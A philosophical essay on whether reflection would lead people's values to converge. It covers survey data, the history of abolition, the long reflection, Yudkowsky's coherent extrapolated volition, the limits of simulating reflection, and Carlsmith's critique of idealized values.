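Surveys can at least show whether countries' values are becoming more alike, although nobody can keep twelve societies apart for 30,000 generations. The best-known is the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, describes an analysis of 40 questions that the survey repeated until 2022, covering 76 countries and about 400,000 people. For each question, the researchers measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, including by 42% for whether children should learn obedience and by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable.

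The gap grew mainly because rich Western countries became more tolerant while many others changed less. Wealth affected values differently in different places. Incomes in Hong Kong and Canada grew by similar amounts after 2000, but the share of people who considered responsibility an important quality for children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell slightly in Canada. Talhelm compares modernisation to water on a seed, because it gives people more resources to develop whatever values they already had.

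The divergence also appears among countries that have taken part in the survey repeatedly, so it is not only a result of more countries joining over the years. But it seems to have slowed, which is a better reason for caution. Among 33 countries with data from three successive decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not clearly change between the 2000s and the 2010s. The survey's current round, which began in January 2024 and is due to finish in 2026, may show whether the divergence has stopped.

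Talhelm also looks for divergence within China, where growing rice traditionally required more cooperation than growing wheat. He compares each province's history of rice farming with signs of collectivism in the census, such as low divorce rates and three-generation households. The correlation rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, even though the rice provinces had grown richer slightly faster. This is weak evidence because China has only about thirty provinces, so a change of that size could be due to chance. Divorce rates and household size are also indirect measures of what people value.

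Countries can change in the same direction without becoming more alike. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of everyday behaviour. They compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall, though stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. This fits Huemer's account of a general trend, but if every society becomes more permissive at the same speed, the differences between them don't shrink.

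Some groups of countries do converge in their values. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, examined European surveys from 1990 to 2014 and found that the formerly communist countries that joined the European Union had moved closer to Western values, while a new cultural divide was opening elsewhere in Europe. EU members share laws, markets and political institutions, so their convergence might have little to do with people reflecting on their values and reaching the same conclusions.

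Education seems more closely connected with reflection. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports on an analysis by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to those of Americans than less educated people did. Income and social status did not show the same pattern. Huemer could say that educated people have thought more carefully and so come closer to the truth. Muthukrishna argues that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. Both explanations predict these results. To tell them apart, researchers would need to study people educated in schools that developed without Western influence, and few such schools remain.

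These surveys record the values people hold now, and hardly any of the respondents have reflected on their values for long. The results therefore count against the idea that wealth and contact are making everyone's values alike, but they are much weaker evidence of where prolonged reflection would lead.

### Whether abolition was bound to happen

The abolition of slavery looks like a stronger case for convergence, because nearly every society once accepted slavery and no government now defends it. But historians disagree about why abolition happened. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against the slave trade when its Caribbean colonies were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, so Britain had acted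 against its economic interests.

In 1985 Thomas Haskell proposed a different link between capitalism and abolition. He thought that long-distance trade had taught people to keep promises to strangers and to foresee the remote effects of their actions, which made them more likely to feel responsible for suffering far away. If he is right, other commercial societies should have developed strong movements against slavery too. The Dutch are hard to reconcile with this, because they were among the most commercial people in Europe but had no mass movement like Britain's and kept slavery in their colonies until 1863.

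France also shows that abolition could be reversed. It abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after enslaved people had risen up in what is now Haiti. Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France did not abolish it for good until 1848. This fits Christopher Brown's view that abolition depended on political circumstances, though someone who thinks values converge could say that France just took longer to reach the same conclusion as other countries.

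Whether abolition was inevitable or an accident does not settle whether convergence is true. If Williams was right, abolition was close to inevitable, but economic change produced it rather than reflection, and further economic change might bring slavery back. If Brown is right, an accident led people to consider the case against slavery, but good arguments may still have persuaded them, just as penicillin works for anyone who tries it even though it was discovered by accident.

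Better evidence would come from societies that had heard the case against slavery without being pressured to accept it. Few such societies exist, because Britain used treaties and its navy to make other countries give up the slave trade.

### Different starting points

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that reflection can free itself from the values it starts with. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she points out that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value, for example by making them care about their own children. Charles Darwin imagined that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. If such beings reflected on their values, they would begin from those convictions.

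Street uses this to pose a problem for moral realists, who must explain how natural selection is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, human values could be anywhere near correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Realists might reply that our ancestors survived better if they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not caring for children is objectively good.

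Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they already value, together with the facts. They can criticise any one of their values, but only by relying on their other values. She and Parfit disagreed about one of his examples, a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight discomfort next Wednesday. Parfit considered this plainly irrational. Street argued in 2009 that if the man's values really did fit together in this way, he would be making no mistake. More facts or better logic could not settle such a disagreement, because it is about what counts as a mistake.

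All humans, however, share most of their evolutionary history. Street's argument is compatible with all humans reaching the same endpoint and intelligent bees reaching a different one. Whether all humans would reach the same endpoint depends on how much human nature determines where their reflection ends.

Forethought argues that agreeing on a moral theory settles far too little. Suppose two people reflect for a very long time and both become classical utilitarians, who believe in producing as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones no human has ever had, and on which kinds of brain or machine could produce the most of them. Human preferences did not evolve to answer such questions. Forethought compares relying on them to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

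People may also choose to reflect in different ways, a problem that Joe Carlsmith has explored. One person might trust strong intuitions even when they are hard to reconcile, while another might prefer a simple theory and give up any intuition that conflicts with it. Some would refuse to follow an argument that took them too far from their present values. These people could end up with very different values without anyone making an error.

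Moral realism would make people more likely to agree about what is right, but Forethought notes that this might not change what they want. Someone can believe that they ought to give more to charity and still not do it. Even if moral beliefs always motivated people, some would avoid learning about obligations they did not want. Humanity could therefore agree about what is right while still pursuing many different things.

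Forethought also thinks that people's present agreement on practical priorities may not last. If people with different goals each listed improvements to the world, curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty would probably be near the top of every list. As they worked down their lists, they would eventually run out of improvements they all wanted, and one group's next goal might conflict with another's.

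Forethought's comparison between a ten-metre walk and a hundred-mile walk also applies to reflection, because people have done very little of it so far. Forethought pictures reflection as at least partly a random walk, which would carry people further apart as they went on. But two people who keep walking due north will meet at the pole, wherever they start. The comparison shows that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but it doesn't rule out that reflection would lead people to the same values.

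Forethought still recommends acting mostly as if there were broad convergence. If no two people's values would converge, the future would probably be worth very little by any one person's standards, and that person could do hardly anything about it. If many people's values would converge, each of them could help bring about a future that all of them would find much better. This argument is about where effort does the most good, so it doesn't make convergence any more likely.

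### How many reflections it would take

If people could run independent reflections through to the end, the number needed to find every endpoint would depend on how many endpoints there were and how often reflection reached each one. Suppose there are 20 endpoints and each reflection is equally likely to end at any of them. The first reflection always finds a new endpoint. Finding the second takes 20/19 reflections on average, because 19 of the 20 are still undiscovered. The third takes 20/18, and so on up to the last, which takes 20. Finding all 20 therefore takes about 72 reflections on average.

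The number of reflections needed to find every endpoint grows slightly faster than the number of endpoints. Finding all of 1,000 equally likely endpoints would take about 7,500 reflections on average, and finding all of a million would take about 14 million. Both totals are far smaller than 2^200.

Endpoints are unlikely to be equally common, though, and rare ones are much harder to find. If one reflection in a million leads to a particular endpoint, reaching it takes a million reflections on average. After 72 reflections, the chance of having found it is about 1 in 14,000. An explorer could quickly find every common endpoint without learning that this one exists.

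Explorers could estimate how much they were missing even though they would not know beforehand how many endpoints there were. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose 100 people reflect independently, and 30 of them end up with value systems that none of the others reached. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next person has about a 30% chance of ending somewhere new.

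This works because exactly 30 of the 100 people reached an endpoint that none of the other 99 reached. Whoever finished last would have reached a new endpoint only if they were one of those 30, so a new participant chosen in the same way should have about a 30% chance of reaching one.

Researchers could use the estimate to test the view that reflection ends in few places. If 1,000 independent reflections produced only a handful of endpoints, each reached many times, further reflections of the same kind would find little new. If most of them ended in different places, that would be strong evidence against the view. Nobody can yet run the test properly, because no one has reflected until their values would no longer change, and it would be hard to tell if they had.

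The result would also depend on whom the explorers chose. A hundred graduates of the same philosophy department might reach only three endpoints, and the Good–Turing estimate would wrongly suggest that hardly any others existed. The count could also range from one to 100 depending on which differences the explorers treated as important, because there is no neutral test of whether two value systems are effectively the same.

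Even a good sample would show only how often reflection reached new endpoints. If two of 1,000 reflections ended somewhere that no other did, about one in 500 further reflections would probably reach a new endpoint. The estimate wouldn't show whether that endpoint was worse than all the others or much better.

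## The view that time and computing power could cover the space

Nobody has yet had enough time to reflect on their values until those values stopped changing. MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, want humanity to take that time in a long reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an AI that would predict where such reflection would lead, so people would not have to wait for it.

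### The long reflection

In Ord and MacAskill's proposal, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then works out what is valuable during the long reflection, and only afterwards acts on the answer, for example by settling other star systems. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Ord suggested in *The Precipice* (2020) that the reflection might last centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in a research agenda, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million.

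MacAskill has also imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, in an interview quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020). He considers this a small investment, because humanity or its descendants might survive for billions of years. Together, the participants would live 10^14 years. If the hundred billion people who have ever lived averaged fifty years each, they lived about 5 × 10^12 years in total, so the long reflection would contain about twenty times as much human life as all of history and prehistory. Yet if every participant examined one value system a day, they would get through about 4 × 10^16, which is enough to cover every combination of answers to only 55 yes-or-no questions.

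Ord hopes that the participants would converge but allows that they might not, in which case the aim would be to find the future that best reconciles the remaining views. Forethought illustrates how this could work with a case in which most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar world and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

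This bargain works because neither group minds much what the other does with its share. But people who think some ways of treating digital minds are monstrous would object to them even in another galaxy. The groups would also still need to have explored enough to know what to bargain for.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out the volition of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

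Extrapolating what Fred would want is easy when he is missing only one fact. It is much harder when he would need years of education to understand the question, because those years could change him in several different ways. Yudkowsky therefore defines three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation.

Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and whether they do depends on things nobody can know or compute, their volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want the banana if they got it, but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at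 a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

The AI would act where many people's volitions agreed and had little spread or muddle. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people in the remote future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

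Where the extrapolation varies widely because it depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If nearly everything proved too unpredictable or contradictory, it should shut down safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky treated the details as tentative. Before he finished the essay, he had come to think that fixed rules about how much agreement the AI needs might make it too hard to replace a bad starting point with a better one.

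The rule about open options greatly reduces how much the AI has to explore, because it only has to examine enough value trajectories to find what nearly all of them have in common. But if reflection leads people to many different endpoints, those endpoints may have little in common, and the AI would then leave most questions about values unresolved.

It is also sometimes unclear how to leave an option open. Suppose the AI cannot predict whether people would eventually approve of creating vast numbers of digital minds. If it lets people create them, nobody can later undo the fact that they existed. If it forbids this for 10,000 years, minds that might have had good lives during that time never will. People cannot say which policy keeps more options open without some view about which options matter.

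### How much computing power could cover

Forethought expects advanced AI to make simulated reflections possible. If ten billion people each ran a billion of them, there would be 10^19 in all. If each reflection examined a different value system, together they would cover every combination of answers to about 63 yes-or-no questions, because 2^63 is about 9 × 10^18.

Ten times as many reflections would cover only about 3.3 more questions. People would need about 10^41 times as many reflections to cover all 2^200 value systems in the earlier count.

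The 10^19 reflections may be physically possible. Stocker cites an estimate that all the humans who ever lived have performed about 10^36 mental computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 every second. On these figures, a year of human thought takes about 2 × 10^23 computations, and a million-year reflection takes about 2 × 10^29. The computer could finish all 10^19 reflections in a little over three weeks, but it would need about 10^40 years to run one for each of the 2^200 value systems. Estimates of how much computing a brain does vary widely, but this barely affects the conclusion, because a computer a thousand times faster would cover only ten more questions.

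Whether 63 questions are enough depends on how many questions people have to examine in combination. If there are 60, the reflections could cover every combination almost nine times, but if there are 80, they would cover only about one combination in 120,000. Computing power would therefore make a decisive difference if the number of interacting questions falls in a fairly narrow range, from about 40 to about 70. Below that range, a large human effort might be enough without it, and above that range, even computing power would fall far short.

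The figure of 63 also depends on somebody dividing the work so that no two reflections examine the same value system. People running their own reflections would have no reason to coordinate in this way. Forethought expects that many would allow only reflections that kept some favoured starting belief, such as environmentalism or a particular religion, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Billions of reflections might then repeatedly examine the same few regions.

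### What a sample could show

Explorers might not need to cover the whole space. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the country has a million voters or a billion. Similarly, explorers could use 1,000 randomly chosen reflections to estimate, to within about three points, the share of all reflections that end in a value system that permits slavery, however many value systems are possible. A billion such reflections would almost certainly include any outcome that occurs once in a hundred million.

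A sample can also turn up good value systems. If explorers pick 3,000 value systems at random, the chance that none is among the best thousandth of all value systems is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, however large the space is. But the explorers have to be able to recognise a good value system when they find one, and some in the best thousandth may be far worse than the very best. Forethought argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, a value system could be better than 99.9% of the others and still miss nearly all of that value.

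These calculations also assume that the reflections are independent, but reflections run on the same AI system would share its mistakes. Suppose the correlation between the errors of any two reflections is 0.01. The average of n reflections is then only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + 0.01(n − 1)) independent ones. A hundred reflections would be worth about 50 independent ones, and a billion about 100. After the first few thousand, explorers would gain almost nothing by running more reflections of the same kind. They would learn more by using simulators built on different principles, or by simulating civilisations with very different histories.

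### The cost of waiting

Humanity would have to survive the long reflection, which is why Ord puts safety first. Stocker reports that Ord puts the risk of extinction this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be (5/6)^100, or about 1 in 80 million. A 99% chance would require reducing the risk to about 1 in 10,000 per century.

If humanity were safe, people who care mainly about the very long run would see little loss in waiting. The expansion of the universe gradually carries galaxies out of reach, but Ord estimates that each year of delay reduces what humanity could ever affect by only about one part in five billion, or two parts in a million over 10,000 years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that by utilitarian standards, a delay of more than ten million years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe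 by one percentage point.

The people alive during the delay might see it differently. Stocker asks why 500 generations should give up new technologies and other gains for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who objected to treating the living as pillars that hold up a floor for others to dance on.

Stocker also thinks that some group would probably end the long reflection early. If the first group to settle the galaxy could claim much of it, each group would have a reason to leave before the others. Everyone would know this, and the more likely a departure seemed, the less anyone would gain by staying. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep the long reflection going, and whether to accept such institutions is among the questions people are meant to consider during it.

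### A world standing still

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that the many small choices of ordinary life keep adding up to irreversible change. A government that prevented such change for centuries would have to be much more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under it might come to regard an unchanging world of debate as ideal. If ending the debate required wide agreement, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, causing the lock-in that the period of debate was meant to prevent.

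One commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the dispute is ultimately a difference in values, since Hanson does not want present human values to steer the distant future. This might explain why he sees little benefit in a long reflection, but it does not answer his objection, because people who care a great deal about finding the right values have at least as much reason to fear a government that nobody can remove.

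The standard of thinking might also decline. An engineer whose bridge collapses learns that the calculations were wrong, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. Moral philosophers rarely get such clear corrections, and a society that had paused growth and expansion would get fewer of them. Some ideas might spread because they were flattering to believe or risky to deny. And if the economy stopped growing, groups could gain only if others lost, so each would have a motive to argue for whatever moral view entitled it to more.

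MacAskill's version of the long reflection leaves some room for learning from experience. He wants different societies to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them so that people could show their preferences by moving. Science and technology could presumably also advance, as long as nobody took steps that others could not reverse. But if Hanson is right that ordinary choices accumulate into irreversible change, someone would have to decide which of those choices to forbid.

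### Choices that come before safety

Humanity might have to settle many of the long reflection's questions before it could begin. Stocker gives the example of nuclear war. Eliminating that risk might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would be the kind of momentous choice that people were supposed to postpone. MacAskill has suggested that the participants might first enhance their own intelligence, but this would change human nature before they had considered whether to do so.

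Those earlier choices could also bias the participants. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. Stocker doubts that a future society's philosophers could judge fairly whether conscious AI systems had mattered if their society had become safe by creating and destroying trillions of them.

Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. Governments can let a treaty lapse or amend a constitution, while a genetic change that has spread through the population is much harder to remove. So waiting may still be worthwhile despite the objection, because people could postpone the choices that safety does not force on them. But the objection does undermine the sequence of stages. According to EA Forum, critics conclude that humanity cannot put safety wholly before reflection, because the two conflict too often.

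### The case for a Deep Reflection

A much faster reflection would avoid some of these problems. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, concedes that freezing progress for a thousand years is not feasible and notes that Ord did not intend the idea as an exact plan. But once AI can do intellectual work, it might make more progress on questions of value in a few years than humans would in a thousand. People could then complete what the essay calls a Deep Reflection before beginning to settle the galaxy.

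Humanity would be much more likely to survive a shorter period. Even at Ord's estimated risk of one in six per century, it would have about a 98% chance of surviving ten years. A ten-year period also wouldn't require sacrifices from 500 generations. People would still be tempted to leave early, but governments might manage to restrain them for a decade.

The main argument for waiting at all comes from earlier societies. If people had settled other planets a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and today they might take factory farming. Every society has thought its own values were good enough, so people now should not trust the same feeling. This is a strong reason to expect that present values contain serious mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect that a few years of reflection would find them, since war, revolt and commerce also helped to end slavery.

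The essay also argues that anyone who opposes more reflection before big decisions should probably favour less of it, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. But someone could believe that reflection usually improves decisions and still think that ten more years of it wouldn't be worth the delay.

Stocker had already considered a fast reflection in 2020 and objected that people would first have to build the machine, and might take irreversible steps while doing so. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* commented that each step in a long argument might contain a mistake, so the more steps people take without checking their conclusions against the world, the more likely they are to go badly wrong. If each step is 99% reliable, an argument of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no mistake, and one of 1,000 steps has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Faster thinking makes long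 arguments easier to produce but doesn't check them. The commenter concluded that people should reflect while they expand, which would give them experience to learn from but might also spread their mistakes.

### Predicting values without living through the change

Both simulated reflection and Yudkowsky's proposal depend on someone being able to predict how values would change. Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt such predictions in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that no society can scientifically predict what it will later discover, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean already making it. If new moral ideas change people's values, the same reasoning applies to values.

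Popper's argument concerns a society predicting itself. An AI that knew much more than humans might predict their conclusions as a teacher can often predict a student's, having already worked through the same material. But the AI would have to work through the ideas itself, at least where no human had done so before. It would then be exploring the trajectory on humanity's behalf, and its prediction would be only as good as its judgement of which arguments would convince people.

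The predictions would also lose accuracy over time. Yudkowsky accepts that no simulation of a person could be perfect, however powerful the computer, because unpredictable quantum events would make the person and the simulation diverge. If small errors doubled with every year of simulated reflection, measuring the person's brain ten times more precisely would extend the reliable forecast by only about 3.3 years. Yudkowsky hopes that populations would be easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition without knowing what any one of them would think. This would help only if individual differences cancelled out. If a few influential people could change a whole society's direction, as in Brown's account of abolition, the society might be no easier to predict than they are.

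There is some evidence that people are currently poor at predicting changes in their own values. In a study of more than 19,000 people, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) found that people of all ages believed they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next.

AI is better at predicting the values that people already have. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a standard social survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. But reproducing someone's opinions from an interview is a very different task from working out what they would think after a million years.

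Changes in public opinion also follow some regular patterns. Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) predicted that a moral opinion would gain support if people could defend it by appealing to harm or fairness, and that opinions better suited to such arguments would gain support faster. Both predictions held in 44 years of American polls. The pattern might not last if people began to give less weight to harm and fairness.

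Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to study prediction over a much longer period. They collected texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained two language models on each century's texts, to stand in for the people of that time. They described each model's values by its answers to questions on 19 topics. In one test, another AI system learned from the values of each century in turn and scored higher the closer it came to the values of later centuries.

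Some of the methods tested adopted the values of the current century, while others extended past trends in a straight line or a curve. A method that made no forecast got the best score, 31.7, and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. With a different training technique, forecasting raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. Straight-line forecasts usually did worse than adopting current values or fitting a curve, which suggests that moral change does not follow a simple trend.

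Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Almost all of the texts are in English, and the models reflected the historical changes in values only to a limited extent. The researchers also built every model from one already trained on modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model may contain some information about later centuries. The texts also record only one course of history, over nine centuries. A method that predicted all nine centuries correctly might still be unable to predict the other courses history could have taken.

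Predicting people's values can also change them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and other researchers reported that the diversity of ideas in people's conversations with GPT models fell suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. They suggest that the models learn people's opinions and feed them back. Other causes are possible, but an AI that told people what they would eventually value could also reduce the diversity of ideas, on a larger scale. Yudkowsky wanted his AI not to reveal its reasoning, partly because he thought people should work out their own philosophies.

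### What to do with the results

If the simulated people were conscious, the explorers would have created an enormous population before finding out whether they should. In 10^19 reflections of a million years each, these people would live through 10^25 years of experience. If only one year in a trillion were miserable, that would be 10^13 miserable years, about twice as many years as all humans have lived so far.

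Yudkowsky thinks the AI might avoid this by predicting people without simulating them in full, as one person can guess another's reaction without creating a new mind. He admits that such predictions would be less accurate and might be systematically biased. They might also fail to settle some questions, including which simulations count as conscious, and the AI would need that answer before it could safely begin.

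Someone would also have to compare the results. A person who read one report a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about 28 million in eighty years, less than 3% of their own billion. They would have to rely on summaries, whose writers would decide which differences to mention. Explorers could start by counting how many reflections reached each kind of conclusion, without reading the arguments. But the counts would partly depend on how the reflections were set up, and they wouldn't show whether the common conclusions were good.

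Each endpoint is also likely to look best by its own standards. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that several ways of extrapolating human wishes would each lead to a result that is acceptable by its own standards. He is content with any of them as long as it is a good place to live. That is reasonable if the endpoints are all good, but people need a standard from outside the endpoints to judge whether they are.

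Yudkowsky suggests that a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness might review the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. He also points out that such a judge could go badly wrong. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been glad to learn that slavery had ended by 2000 but disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition had been a mistake. Vetoing every shocking future would have ruled out that one, but a judge who had learned to ignore shock could approve a future that really was terrible.

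## The view that exploring cannot decide what to value

A tolerant judge who reviewed the predicted endpoints would need some basis for choosing among them, and more exploring might not provide one. Suppose explorers had examined all 2^200 value systems without error and without using any resources. They would know what living by each one was like, who would come to endorse it, and how. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives reasons to think that they would still have to decide what to value.

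### What an ideal self is for

Carlsmith criticizes idealizing subjectivism, a view that had been his own best guess. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. The idealized version might know every relevant fact, imagine each option vividly, or have completed a very long process of reflection. The word "because" separates the view from moral realism. A realist can agree that a perfectly informed person would recognise what is valuable, but thinks its value doesn't depend on that person's attitude. An idealizing subjectivist thinks the idealized person's attitude makes it valuable, and only relative to that person.

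The view is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values even if there are no objective moral facts. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy but would stop caring about its happiness if he knew that Doggo is a robot with no feelings. In another example, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. If an idealized Harriet would lose the cruel desire, Harriet is making a mistake by her own standards.

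Alfred's case is simple because learning one missing fact would correct him. Harriet's problem is two conflicting desires rather than a missing fact, and somebody has to explain why the ideal Harriet keeps one and loses the other. Carlsmith contrasts people like her with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote its only goal, making paperclips, in one fixed place. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. Human beings have no such place to check, because their desires, habits and principles are mixed together and often conflict. Idealizing a human being therefore has to produce a set of values, not just preserve an existing goal as it does for Clippy, and different ways of idealizing the same person may produce different values.

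### Choosing a way to idealize

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic machines. He says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain them any better to someone with a human brain. The present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe after the same enhancement, but he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed, so agreeing afterward does not show which process to trust.

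David Hume held that people can learn from facts how to reach their ends, but not which ends to have. If he was right, they can't find the right process from the facts alone. Full information seems a natural choice, because someone who has it can't be missing anything about the world, but it would not help Harriet decide which desire to keep any more than her present knowledge does. Nor would it help her decide how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition. Physicists can favour simple theories because such theories have tended to predict well, but without moral facts there is nothing comparable to predict.

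It is also unclear how much authority a fully informed being should have over the creature it came from. Someone deciding whether to put down an old dog would not normally ask what the dog would want if it had the mind of a god. Carlsmith wonders what makes the human case different.

Full information may not fit into one person's experience. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls the argument that someone who has had a first kiss can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. An explorer could send out many copies of themselves and let each have one first kiss, but whoever compared the reports would not have had all of those experiences.

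A person could instead use whichever process they already favour. Yudkowsky's proposal partly does this by consulting people's wishes about who they want to be. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as about what to value. Carlsmith also asks why a person's opinions about reflection should overrule all their other opinions. Harriet's wish to be kinder, for example, is a desire about her desires, but it is still one desire among many. And if nobody can be wrong about which process to favour, a man who prefers to keep his current beliefs and never learn anything more is making no mistake.

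The definition becomes circular if we reply that the man would choose a better process if he were idealized, because we are then using an idealized self to decide what counts as idealizing. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select.

Suppose 100 idealized versions of the same person vote on three futures: a familiar one, an adventurous one and a blissful one.

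| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Familiar | Adventurous | Blissful |
| 35 | Blissful | Adventurous | Familiar |
| 25 | Adventurous | Blissful | Familiar |

The familiar future gets the most first choices, so it wins if only those are counted. If the future with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters switch to their second choice, the blissful future beats the familiar one by 60 votes to 40. If each self gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, the adventurous future wins with 125 points, against 95 for the blissful one and 80 for the familiar one.

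The selves could not settle which of the three rules to use by holding another vote. Each would rank the rules by the futures they lead to, so the votes would divide exactly as before. Whichever rule they used for this vote, whether counting first choices, elimination or the points system, would win.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, considers letting a person's ideal selves vote. Horne is fairly confident that some voting rule could overcome the technical problems, such as ties, but mainly objects that real people could rarely work out the result and might not be motivated to act on it. The example adds another difficulty, which is that several rules may each give a clear answer, with nothing to settle which answer counts.

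Adding more checks does not help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He can always ask why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another team to check the checkers. In an actual investigation, people can stop when further checking is no longer worth the effort. But idealizing subjectivism needs a process whose result defines what is valuable, and any process that stops early might contain a mistake that a longer one would have corrected.

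### Looking for instructions from oneself

So far the problems have been circularity and indeterminacy, the lack of a single answer. Carlsmith calls his remaining complaint passivity, using a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A woman might believe that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then get full information. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. But she would try to find out what she should do, which returns her to the same question.

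The woman can escape by choosing, and by her own theory whatever she chooses will be right. But Carlsmith argues that she has only learned from her theory how to imitate someone, and at the end there is no one left to imitate. He concludes that people partly create their values by choosing them, and that they have to do this throughout reflection as well as at the end.

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to take that self as a guide. Even if every way of idealizing him made him cruel, he could still decide how to respond to that fact about himself.

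### The ghost civilization

To see what exploring could still contribute, Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time. It never tires, and it can rewind history, change something and watch what happens instead. He trusts the ghost partly because it is alone and not much cleverer than he is, and he would be inclined to listen if it advised him against doing something.

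He then removes the ghost's limits. It can copy itself, bring in any actual or possible person, create new creatures, and alter its own mind while many copies watch for signs of trouble. It can build a galaxy-sized brain or a whole civilization. When the ghosts have explored for as long as they like, they report back on what they value. They would face none of the limits on time and computing power that restrict real explorers.

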